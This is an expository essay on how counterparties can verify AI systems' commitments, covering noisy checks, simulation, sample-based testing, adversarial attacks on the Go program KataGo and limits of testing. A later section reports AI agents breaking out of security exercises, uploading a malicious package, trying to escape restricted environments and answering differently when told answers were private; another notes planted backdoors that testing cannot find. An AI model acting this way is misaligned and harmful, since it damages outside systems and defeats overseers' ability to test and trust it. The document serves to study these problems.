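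Let *ε* be the probability that the check is wrong, *x* the probability that the system chooses high output, and *y* the probability that the rival keeps its output low after a report of "moderate". (After a report of "high", it always does.) The rival gains 1 by matching its reply to what the system really does, whichever that is. So after a contrary report, it is indifferent when an error and a real departure are equally likely:

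*xε* = (1 − *x*)(1 − *ε*), which gives *x* = 1 − *ε*.

The system must also be indifferent between its two outputs. High output pays 3, plus 2 if the rival's output is low, and moderate output pays 4, plus 2 if the rival's output is low. Hence

3 + 2(1 − *ε* + *εy*) = 4 + 2(*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*y*), which gives *y* = (1 − 4*ε*)/(2 − 4*ε*).

When *ε* is 0.01, the system keeps its commitment with probability 0.99, and the rival ignores a contrary report about 49% of the time. The system's average payoff is 5 − *ε*/(1 − 2*ε*), or about 4.99. So in this equilibrium, a nearly perfect check gives nearly the full benefit.

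The benefit also declines slowly as the check gets worse. The system gets about 4.88 when the check is 90% accurate and 4.5 when it is 75% accurate. Below 75%, the formula would make *y* negative, so the equilibrium disappears and the system's payoff drops to 4. (Turocy's calculations show it reappearing at 25% accuracy or less, since a check that is usually wrong is informative if one reads it backwards.)

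This equilibrium makes sense even if a policy stored in a file never randomizes. The rival may be dealing with one of many operators, 1% of whom deploy a system that departs from the commitment. The rival must be unable to tell in advance whether its operator is one of them.

Unfortunately, the game also has Bagwell's equilibrium and another in which the system chooses high output only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one close to full commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that for almost all payoffs, a game with small noise has equilibrium outcomes near at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise. This rules out a general collapse of commitment under small noise, but it doesn't establish which equilibrium the players should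 expect.

### False alarms do more harm than missed breaches

*Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) notes that Bagwell's theorem requires the same set of signals to be possible whatever the leader does. It also finds that a first mover can keep an advantage despite noisy signals when the firms choose from infinitely many quantities.

If a check never raises a false alarm but misses 1% of departures, a report of "moderate" proves that the system has departed, so the rival raises its output. Departing would then give the system 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 6 = 4.02 on average, so it stays with high output and gets 5. Full commitment would survive even if the check missed almost half of all departures. If instead the check catches every departure but raises false alarms on 1% of honest policies, the rival can again dismiss any contrary report as an error, and full commitment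 fails as before.

This is a reason to have the operator supply a proof, as with the programs that cooperate only when they have a proof. An honest operator with a valid proof never triggers a false alarm, so the counterparty can treat a missing proof as a warning.

Unreliable execution can help too. Oechssler and Schlag, whose work on Bagwell's example comes up below, report a result by Adolph (1996) that commitment returns if players sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their choices. Suppose the AI system means to choose high output but by accident chooses moderate output 2% of the time, while the check is wrong 1% of the time. After a contrary report, the probability of a real departure is

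(0.02 × 0.99) / (0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.67.

The rival therefore acts on the report, and the system has a reason to avoid deliberate departures. In the example, this generally works when the system's mistakes are more common than the check's. Private information may have a similar effect. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), Maggi found in 1998 that private information restores the leader's advantage even without random choices. A rival that doesn't know the system's costs can't be sure in advance how much the system will produce, so it has more reason to heed the report.

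Bagwell's argument also affects promises and threats differently. He proved that the equilibria without random choices are the same under noise as when both sides move at once. In one of these equilibria of the entry game, the AI system is ready to fight and the entrant stays out. Being ready to fight doesn't lower the system's payoff while nobody enters, so the system gains nothing by secretly switching to accommodation, and the threat can still deter entry under noise.

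If readiness to fight lowered the system's payoff by 0.1 per period, the system would gain by switching whenever the entrant was certain to stay out, and Bagwell's problem would return. With a 99% check, there would still be a mixed equilibrium that gives the system a payoff of about 3.90, almost as much as with a perfect check. A promise has this problem from the start if keeping it lowers the system's payoff every time, as careful handling of a customer's data does.

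### Which equilibrium people reach

In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) asked where populations of players would end up if successful strategies spread. They used slightly different payoffs, and their results mostly favour Bagwell.

The equilibrium close to full commitment is hard to settle into because each side's adjustment gives the other a reason to change. If rivals act on contrary reports, nearly all leaders keep their commitments. Contrary reports are then mostly errors, so rivals start to ignore them. That makes departures profitable, and as leaders depart more often, rivals start to act on the reports again. Under the standard replicator dynamic, in which a strategy's share grows when it does better than average, the population can circle this equilibrium indefinitely. But a population that starts close enough to the equilibrium without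 commitment converges to it, and the range of such starting points doesn't vanish as the noise goes to zero.

In finite populations with rare random changes of strategy, the equilibrium without commitment prevails in the long run if there are more than 1/*ε* players, where *ε* is the noise. With 1% noise, that means more than 100 players. The commitment equilibrium prevails only if players continuously switch to the best reply to what everyone else is doing. Oechssler and Schlag consider the information this would require somewhat unrealistic.

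People behaved differently in the laboratory experiment reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), where 142 participants played a similar game for small sums, each time with a new partner. Leaders hid their choices in envelopes, and a numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the follower received a true or a false report. The table shows how many leaders chose the committed action.

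| Accuracy of the report | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction looks plausible in the first round when reports are 90% accurate, but it fails as players gain experience. The followers mostly trusted the reports. Bagwell's equilibrium requires them to ignore a report of commitment, and they did so in only 16 of 212 cases. The leaders learned that commitment worked and used it more. The groups were small, and the experiment is a weak test of how followers respond to contrary reports because they received so few.

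The laboratory evidence is more direct than the evolutionary models, but it comes from people who acted on the report without reasoning further. Software that calculates more exactly might reason further. An operator could also program its software to always act on what the check reports. This would restore full commitment in Bagwell's example, but the rival wouldn't want that, because the rival gets about 2 when the system commits and 4 when it doesn't. A customer who benefits from a seller's promise has a much better reason to be known for acting on every report.

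### Learning a policy from a sample

Some checks are uncertain because the counterparty has seen only a limited number of actions. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a leader who commits to a randomized strategy and a follower who estimates its probabilities from only *N* observed actions.

In one of their examples, the leader chooses an action with probability *p*. The leader's average payoff is *p* if the follower estimates this probability at one half or less, and −*p* if the estimate is higher. If the follower observes *p* exactly, the best commitment is *p* = 1/2, which gives a payoff of 1/2. But if the follower estimates *p* from an odd number *N* of observations, the estimate is too high exactly half the time, however large *N* is, so the average payoff from this commitment falls to 0. More observations make the errors smaller, but even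 an arbitrarily small overestimate leads the follower to respond in the way that gives the leader −1/2.

The leader can solve this by choosing a *p* that leaves a margin below one half. If the follower sees 100 actions and the leader chooses *p* = 0.4, the follower's estimate of *p* exceeds one half less than 2% of the time, and the leader's average payoff is about 0.39. Muthukumar and Sahai show how to choose such margins in general. As the number of observations *N* grows, the leader's payoff approaches the one under exact observation, and the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*. The leader needs more observations when it has more actions to choose from.

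An AI system that wants to deter entry while fighting as rarely as possible has the same problem, because the entrant stays out only if it thinks a fight is more likely than not. In many samples of 100 test entries, a system that fights 51% of entries would appear to fight too rarely to deter the entrant, while one that fights 60% would rarely appear so. A system that always fights needs no margin for sampling error, because it fights every test entry.

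In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a follower's mistakes can only help the leader. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, the leader's payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4 when the follower sees a single action instead of the whole strategy. Leaders in such games have no reason to help followers learn their policies.

### Departures that look the same

A check can detect some differences perfectly and others not at all. For instance, an attacker might see whether a guard is at the main gate, but not which of two hidden posts the guard is at when away from it. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) analyses commitment in such cases, using the following game. The leader chooses a row, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

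| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays *a*, which is its best action whatever the follower does. The follower replies with B, and the leader gets 2. If the follower can observe everything, the leader can commit to playing *a* half the time and *b* the other half. The follower is then willing to play A, and the leader gets 6.5.

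Now suppose the follower can't tell *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*. The follower can't trust a promise to play *b*, because *a* looks the same and always gives the leader more. The leader can still commit to how often it plays from each pair. Its best option is to play *a* and *d* half the time each, while the follower plays A and B half the time each, which gives the leader 3.5. Against that mix, *c* would give the leader no more than *d*, so the leader has no reason to switch to *c*.

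Random error doesn't cause the loss from 6.5 to 3.5, so repeating the check wouldn't recover any of it. An AI supplier might have the same problem if customers can verify its prices but not how carefully it works. It can commit to the prices, but customers will expect it to choose whatever level of care then suits it best.

### Paying to simulate

A counterparty may have an accurate check that costs money to run. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting a company's AI manage them. If the AI is honest, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told it to steal, the company gets $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without a check, she keeps her money in the bank.

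Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do. In one equilibrium, the company instructs the AI to steal 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the company without checking. In thousands of dollars, trusting without checking gives her 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 on average, and simulating gives her 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25. The company earns 25 by being honest and an average of 150/6 = 25 by stealing. Both sides do better than if Alice kept her money in the bank, but there is still an equilibrium in which she expects theft and stays away.

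Some theft persists because Alice would stop paying for the simulation if the company were always honest. If the simulation costs *c* thousand dollars, the theft rate in this example is *c*/100. A cheaper simulation therefore makes the company more honest, even though Alice doesn't run it more often. She runs it just often enough to remove the company's gain from theft, and that gain doesn't depend on her cost. If the simulation costs more than $20,000, she is better off staying away.

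*The Fragility of Commitment* reports a less encouraging result for many standard games of competition in quantities or prices. In these games, even a small cost of observing the leader's action reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the action were hidden. As in Bagwell's example, commitment regains its value if players reason less exactly. So Alice's result depends on the kind of game she is playing.

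Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off if it takes few enough resources and lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. This means that both players would do better if the simulated player committed first than in any equilibrium without simulation. The proof assumes that the simulation is perfectly reliable, that it predicts even the result of random choices, and that the simulated player can't react to being simulated.

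In other games, simulation can do harm. Suppose player 1 can simulate player 2, and their payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, L is always better for player 2, so player 1 plays D and gets 2. If player 2 knows that player 1 will simulate, player 2 can choose R, and player 1 will see this and reply with U. Player 2's payoff rises from 1 to 2, and player 1's falls from 2 to 1. Player 1 can therefore be worse off for being able to simulate, even if simulating is optional and does not itself reduce its payoff. An entrant can likewise be worse off for being able to read an incumbent's price-war policy.

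Both players can lose if simulation exposes a secret, as inspection would have for the two countries close to war. In another example, two partners could each earn 100 from a joint business, but the second refuses to start it because the first could easily simulate the second and learn the password that protects the profits. A check that revealed only whether the second partner would cooperate would avoid the problem.

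### How much transparency cooperation needs

In the standard theory, programs that read each other have full information. Duclaux and colleagues also tested what happens when each program has only a probabilistic belief about which program it faces. They used eight programs, including DUPOC, in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

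Duclaux and colleagues varied two numbers, transparency and caution. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes, from 0 to 1. Caution is the probability a program requires before it cooperates. For example, at a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates if it believes there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full information. They tried 101 levels of transparency and nine of caution. In one set of tests, programs were harder to tell apart if they behaved similarly, and in the other, they were harder to tell apart if their code looked similar. For each combination, Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread.

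Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With information about behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, at a transparency of 0.47 every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. At a caution level of 1, cooperation required full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled.

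These programs can cooperate even when half the uncertainty about their opponents remains, while in Bagwell's example a 1% error is enough to undo full commitment. Part of the reason is that the programs follow fixed rules. A program defects whenever its belief falls below its caution level, and never treats the unfavourable evidence as an error. But players in the experiment couldn't choose a different level of caution, and the result might not hold if they could.

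The thresholds also depend on the choice of eight programs and on an assumption about which proofs fit within the programs' length limits. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. With partial information, DUPOC also loses its guarantee against exploitation, because its actual opponent may not be one of the programs it has proved cooperative.

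Duclaux and colleagues prove a limit that applies however much information the players have. If each player can switch to any action without changing what the other sees, the equilibria without random choices lead to the same outcomes as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. As in Conitzer's game, information about a policy supports a commitment only if that information would be different if the policy departed from the commitment.

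### When commitment power is private

Even a counterparty that knows what a policy contains may not know how tempted the operator will be to override it. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies contracts in which only one side knows how much it would gain by breaking its promise. In the main example, a borrower offers an interest rate and an investor decides how much to lend. The borrower then either repays with interest or defaults, and if it defaults, a court gives its assets to the investor. Borrowers with more assets have more to lose from default, so they can credibly promise to repay more.

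If the investor can see that a borrower's assets are worth 0.24 in the model's units, the borrower can credibly offer 20% interest and earns 0.16. A borrower with assets of 0.75 or more can offer 50% and earns 0.25. But if the investor can't tell these borrowers apart, both earn 0.16. More generally, every borrower earns only what the borrower with the least valuable assets would earn if everybody knew their value.

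Weak borrowers would like to copy the strong ones' offer and then default. Suppose both offer the same high rate, and the investor lends cautiously because some will default. A strong borrower could then offer slightly less interest. A borrower that plans to default won't pay the interest anyway, so a lower rate doesn't help it, and a smaller loan would hurt it. The investor can therefore infer that the new offer comes from someone who will repay, and lend almost as much as if repayment were certain. Strong borrowers gain from this, so they would abandon the shared high rate. The only offer that survives is the one that even the weakest borrower would honour.

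The inference relies on the Intuitive Criterion, a standard rule in game theory, under which the investor doesn't attribute an unexpected offer to a borrower that could not gain by making it. So disclosure helps only if it rules out the weakest case. Under a credit rating, for example, each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower in its rating band.

The result carries over fairly well to an operator that offers a paid service and privately knows how easily it could override its AI system. An operator with strong safeguards would get no credit for them until an audit distinguished it from operators that can change their systems at will. The result carries over less well to the threat in the entry game. Li's argument depends on adjusting a term, such as interest, that only those who keep their word pay, and the threat has no such term. Also, if the entrant can inspect a deposit,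 the operator's commitment power is no longer private.

Li's model covers a single deal, and Li notes that earlier work on repeated relationships found the opposite, that private information does affect the contracts people make. An operator with thousands of customers may be closer to the repeated case, as long as later customers can find out how it treated earlier ones.

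## What tests reveal about behaviour that has not been seen

An entrant can ask the operator for a copy of the pricing system and test it on some simulated entries. Even if the system fights every one, the entrant still has to judge how it would respond to untested entries.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose the system fails to fight in a fraction *p* of the entries from which the tester draws at random. The chance that *n* independent tests show no failure is

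(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*),

which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in *n* tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 staged entries without a failure, the bound is 0.3%.

A threat needs far fewer tests than that. The entrant stays out if it thinks a fight is more likely than not, and five staged entries that all end in price wars are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the fight rate is above about 55%. Promises need more tests. If a customer has watched an AI system handle 1,000 customer records without a leak, the bound still allows 3,000 leaks in a million records.

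Both calculations assume that real situations come from the same source as the tests, and an entrant that chooses how to enter breaks this assumption. Suppose the system fights every new seller but always accommodates a firm that buys an existing shop, and one staged entry in 2,000 is a purchase. The overall failure rate is then 0.05%, and the system has about a 61% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. A firm that finds the exception can buy a shop and avoid a price war.

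The bound can be adjusted for such differences, but only within limits. If no situation is more than *w* times as common in reality as in the tests, the real failure rate is below 3*w*/*n*. For an entrant that always buys a shop, *w* is 2,000, so 1,000 tests give a bound of 6, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 1. If the tests never include a purchase, running more of them doesn't help.

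The tests must also be independent, because a thousand rewordings of one entry by one firm are closer to one test than to a thousand.

### Reconstructing a program from its play

A tester can choose situations instead of drawing them at random, and one well-chosen experiment might reveal more than many random ones. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can work out a hidden policy from its behaviour, with and without running their own experiments. The 75 hidden policies are programs that language models had written for contests in five games, including poker and BattleSnake, in which snakes compete for food on a grid. For each game, the hidden policies were the 15 strongest of 40 programs. The longest has more than 400 lines.

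The models couldn't read a target's code or place it in a position of their choice. In each of five rounds, a model received records of 20 games between the target and opponents drawn from the other 39 programs. It could also write up to five opponents, called probes, and watch the target play them. It then submitted a program that was supposed to act like the target.

Rahmani and colleagues scored each submission by giving it the positions that the target had faced in further games and comparing the two programs' actions. The distance between two actions runs from 0 to 1 and is small for near misses. In poker, for instance, a bet of 90 chips is close to a bet of 100 and far from a fold. For each game, every model began with the same simple starter program. If that program's average distance from the target is 0.5 and the model's best submission averages 0.14, the model has closed 72% of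 the distance.

The twelve models closed between 34% (GPT-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5) of the distance on average, and none reconstructed more than seven of the 75 targets near-perfectly. These scores are slightly inflated because they count each model's best round. Depending on the model, the final submission was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of the targets. But GPT-5.5 cut its average distance from 0.15 to 0.08 when it had a better coding tool and more time to reason, so current models would probably come closer.

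Four of the models also did the task without probes. Probing helped in 16 of the 20 model-game pairs, but the gains were small and uneven. It reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's average distance by 0.052 and GPT-5's by 0.013, and made almost no difference on average for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B. In BattleSnake, GPT-5.4-mini did worse with probes, with a distance of 0.32 compared with 0.21 without them.

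The results depended heavily on the quality of the experiment. GPT-5 wrote an opponent snake that avoided walls, so that games would last longer and produce more varied positions, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that stood still. In one run, GPT-5 hypothesised that the target always headed for the nearest food. It then examined a position where either a vertical or a horizontal move would bring the target closer, and inferred that the target breaks such ties by moving vertically.

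Even a perfect score would not show that a reconstruction includes the target's unused branches. Suppose a BattleSnake program contains the line "if the opponent has circled in a corner for 50 turns, stop avoiding its head", and none of the other 39 programs circles in a corner. A reconstruction without this line would match the target in every scored position. A model could have written a probe that circles, but it would have needed a reason to try that, and finding the line would not have raised its score.

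Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that they measure accuracy only on positions the target visited and that rare positions, or ones an adversary brings about, may matter disproportionately. Their targets were also easy to study in one respect, because they never changed, hid their strategy or reacted to a probe.

An incomplete reconstruction is still useful to an opponent. When Rahmani and colleagues asked models to write a program to beat an opponent's program, the models won more often with a reconstruction of that program than without one, though less often than with the real code. Predicting what an opponent ordinarily does is enough to win an ordinary game, but a counterparty that relies on a threat or a promise needs to know what the other party would do in a situation that may never have come up.

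### KataGo and the circular group

The Go program KataGo shows how badly a strong learned policy can fail in such a situation. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any human professional when it searches through possible continuations before each move. The number of visits measures how much it searches.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022, final version 2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could run its neural network on any position but couldn't see the weights. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

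Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and searched for an attacker again. The second attacker lured KataGo into forming a group of stones that loops back on itself, then captured it. It won over 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. Human experts have since learned the same trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

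KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers an explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group usually needs two secure empty points, or eyes, to survive. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that forms a loop. Loops rarely occurred in KataGo's training games, so the network extrapolated from ordinary groups.

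Random testing against ordinary opponents would almost certainly have missed this. If KataGo had played 10,000 such games without losing a circular group, the tester could have concluded that it loses one in fewer than 0.03% of games against ordinary opponents. But the same network would have lost about 97 of 100 games to the attacker.

### Repairs and new attacks

The developer tried to fix the weakness by training KataGo on more circular groups. From December 2022, 0.08% of its training games started from hand-written positions based on the attack, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against these networks (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

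They also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the problem. The table shows how often attackers beat each network, including Wang and colleagues' earlier results.

| Network | Attack | KataGo-style search (visits per move) | Attacker's wins |
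|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Circular group | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, hand-written positions | Circular group, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Circular group, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with positions from both previous attacks | Larger circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular group, last of the nine attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
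| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Circular group, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Circular group, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then kept KataGo from recapturing. However, all but one of the successful attacks in the table used some form of circular group. People barely notice the differences between these forms, and a novice can learn to defend against them, but the networks didn't generalize from one form to another.

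The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Training against a known attack also takes relatively little compute. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. But each defence worked mainly against attacks that somebody had already found.

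*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a further design change, a network that mixes transformer layers with the older type. This significantly reduced the circular attacker's success. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable to some circular positions.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But a large enough loop, combined with the right mix of other features, can still fool it, and Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved. KataGo released strong new networks in March and April 2026, according to its training site. The site's ratings come from about two million games, all between KataGo networks, so they don't measure resistance to an attacker. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that KataGo has also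 released transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against newly trained circular attackers.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. An attacking agent looked for small changes to the input that would fool the network. Retraining the network cut successful attacks at the main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

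### When the system thinks it is in a test

A tester with a copy of the Go program KataGo can set up any board position. It is much harder to convince a capable AI agent that a test situation is real, because the agent may notice that it isn't. If the agent acts differently when it suspects a test, even a very large number of tests could miss how it behaves in real situations.

This became a practical problem for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026, it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems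 installed it. One of those systems leaked a password, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. But when it staged a similar exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs respectively. The pre-release tests had not revealed this behaviour because none of them combined a security exercise that lacked a permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was real.

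The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was a simulation. Perhaps they recognised that the exercise was staged and reasonably concluded that nobody would get hurt, in which case the 31% and 33% figures overstate the danger. Or perhaps they used the claim as an excuse when the task was impossible, and would do the same on a real network. The exercise can't distinguish between these explanations because the claim was true in every run. The automated auditor that ran the exercise also pushed the models towards misbehaviour, so Anthropic warns against treating the figures as rates for ordinary use.

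The original incident gives some reason to worry about excuses. Anthropic replayed parts of the Claude Mythos 5 transcript, editing the evidence the model saw just before it decided on the malicious upload. With signs of a real network, the model said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it kept acting outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. It abandoned the original upload route only when a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

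So a tester can't simply use the transcript to count only the runs that the model said it took for real. If the model's statements were reliable, this would give a valid bound on its failure rate. For a system that passed 1,000 tests but took only 30 for real, the bound in situations it takes for real would be about 10%, not the 0.3% calculated from all 1,000. But Claude Mythos 5's answers depended on who it thought would read them. When Anthropic interrupted the transcript to ask about possible harm, the model acknowledged it in 13% of its ordinary answers and in 27% of those it was told would stay private.

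Other features of a situation can affect a model's behaviour as much as whether the situation is real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it knew to be real, after assuming that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed that transcript, further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate of action against the company from about 69% to 23%. A reminder of the permitted limits stopped Claude Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A tester who tried the reminder only immediately before the next step would have overestimated its effectiveness.

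For some systems, a tester can avoid the problem by making the test input identical to the real one. If a pricing system receives only a table of rivals and prices, the entrant can copy the format exactly, so the system can't tell the test from real use. But the agents in Anthropic's incidents each worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours on a network full of real websites, and no tester can fully reproduce those conditions.

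### Predicting conduct after release

Replaying records of real work is a partial substitute, since the early part of the record is genuine. Anthropic gave several models the transcripts of the incidents, cut off just before a harmful step, to see what each would do next. Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay of the Claude Mythos 5 transcript, but in almost no replays of a transcript from another model that had gone on to attack its target's neighbours. Claude Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85% of replays of the first transcript and about 75% of the second. Testing only the first transcript would therefore have ranked these two models in the wrong order for the second.

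Replays are also biased because they start the model in the middle of another model's misconduct, which it might never have begun. Anthropic's comparison covered only the model's next step. In a full simulation, the model chooses its own actions from the start, but it can more easily recognise that the situation is simulated. Anthropic also ran several full simulations, and the results varied widely between scenarios. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of the security exercises and tried to escape its restricted environment in 59% of a set of coding tasks, but it never attacked the AI company Hugging Face in a simplified copy of an attack on that company.

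Anthropic has added these scenarios to its standard tests, so future releases should be less likely to fail in the same ways. It says that building tests that give a representative picture of how a system will behave in use is an open research problem. A counterparty can apply the 3/*n* bound only if the tests are drawn in the same way as the real situations, and before release nobody has a sample of the situations that users and rivals will create.

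### What a targeted search adds

Random tests estimate how often a policy fails in ordinary conditions. A targeted search looks for the conditions in which the policy fails most, and can find failures that random tests would almost never hit. If one entry in a million triggers accommodation, a tester needs about three million random entries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A search can do better by following partial successes. Suppose the pricing system fights an ordinary new seller with probability 0.99, a seller with an established local brand with probability 0.9, and a firm that owns part of an existing shop with probability 0.6. A tester who recorded only whether the system fought would need many trials to notice the pattern. A tester who can read the probabilities from a copy of the policy would see them falling, test a firm that buys a whole shop next, and find the exception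 within a few steps. Wang and colleagues' attackers also started with easier opponents, playing earlier versions of KataGo and versions that searched less before the strongest ones.

One confirmed failure shows that the policy has an exception, but a search that finds none shows much less. It doesn't give a bound like 3/*n* on the failure rate, because the search didn't sample at random from the situations the policy will face, and a different search might have found a failure. For example, the nine-round KataGo network beat all but the last of the attackers from its own training, then lost to a new attacker that started from a different point.

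An unsuccessful search does give some idea of what an attack would cost, and that may be enough for a threat to deter entry. An entrant gains only 1 from being accommodated, so it has no reason to look for a form of entry that the system accommodates if finding one would cost more than that. The figures from Go are discouraging, since the attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the compute that went into the network it beat. An entrant could also share its discovery with others, who would pay nothing for the search.

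The operator therefore has a reason to be careful about how others check its policy. An entrant with enough access to confirm that the system usually fights can also search for the entries that the system doesn't fight. The operator could instead have an independent tester run the search and publish only the result, but then the entrant has to trust the tester's skill and honesty.

Searching for exceptions works poorly when a near miss looks the same as any other failure. If an operator trained its system to accommodate any firm whose first message contains a particular 20-digit number, a message with 19 correct digits might trigger the same price war as any other. Cryptographic results show that someone who controls training can plant some behaviours that no feasible amount of testing will find. An entrant that trusts the operator can treat a long, unsuccessful search as reasonable evidence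 that the threat has few exceptions. But if it suspects that the operator planted an exception for a favoured firm, it needs another kind of evidence, such as a proof that covers every input.

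## What can be proved about a learned policy in every situation

A proof that covers every input is easiest when the whole policy fits in a table, because a computer can check every entry. Most learned policies are neural networks, which have no such entries. Researchers can still prove properties of networks, but usually one at a time.

### A poker strategy with a known worst case

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two poker players bet in fixed amounts without seeing each other's cards. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, according to *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019). Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced a nearly perfect strategy for the entire game in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015). They used an algorithm that played against itself and gradually shifted its probabilities towards the actions that would have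 done better. The computation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days, and the compressed data took up 10.9 tebibytes (about 12 trillion bytes).

The program that plays the strategy, Cepheus, loses at most 0.000986 big blinds per hand on average, even to an opponent that knows its strategy and never makes a mistake. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.) A computer finds this figure by calculating the best response to the strategy, working backwards from the end of the game. When it is Cepheus's turn, the computer averages the results using the strategy's probabilities for each action. When it is the opponent's turn, the computer uses those probabilities to infer which cards Cepheus is likely to hold, then picks the action that wins the opponent the most on average.

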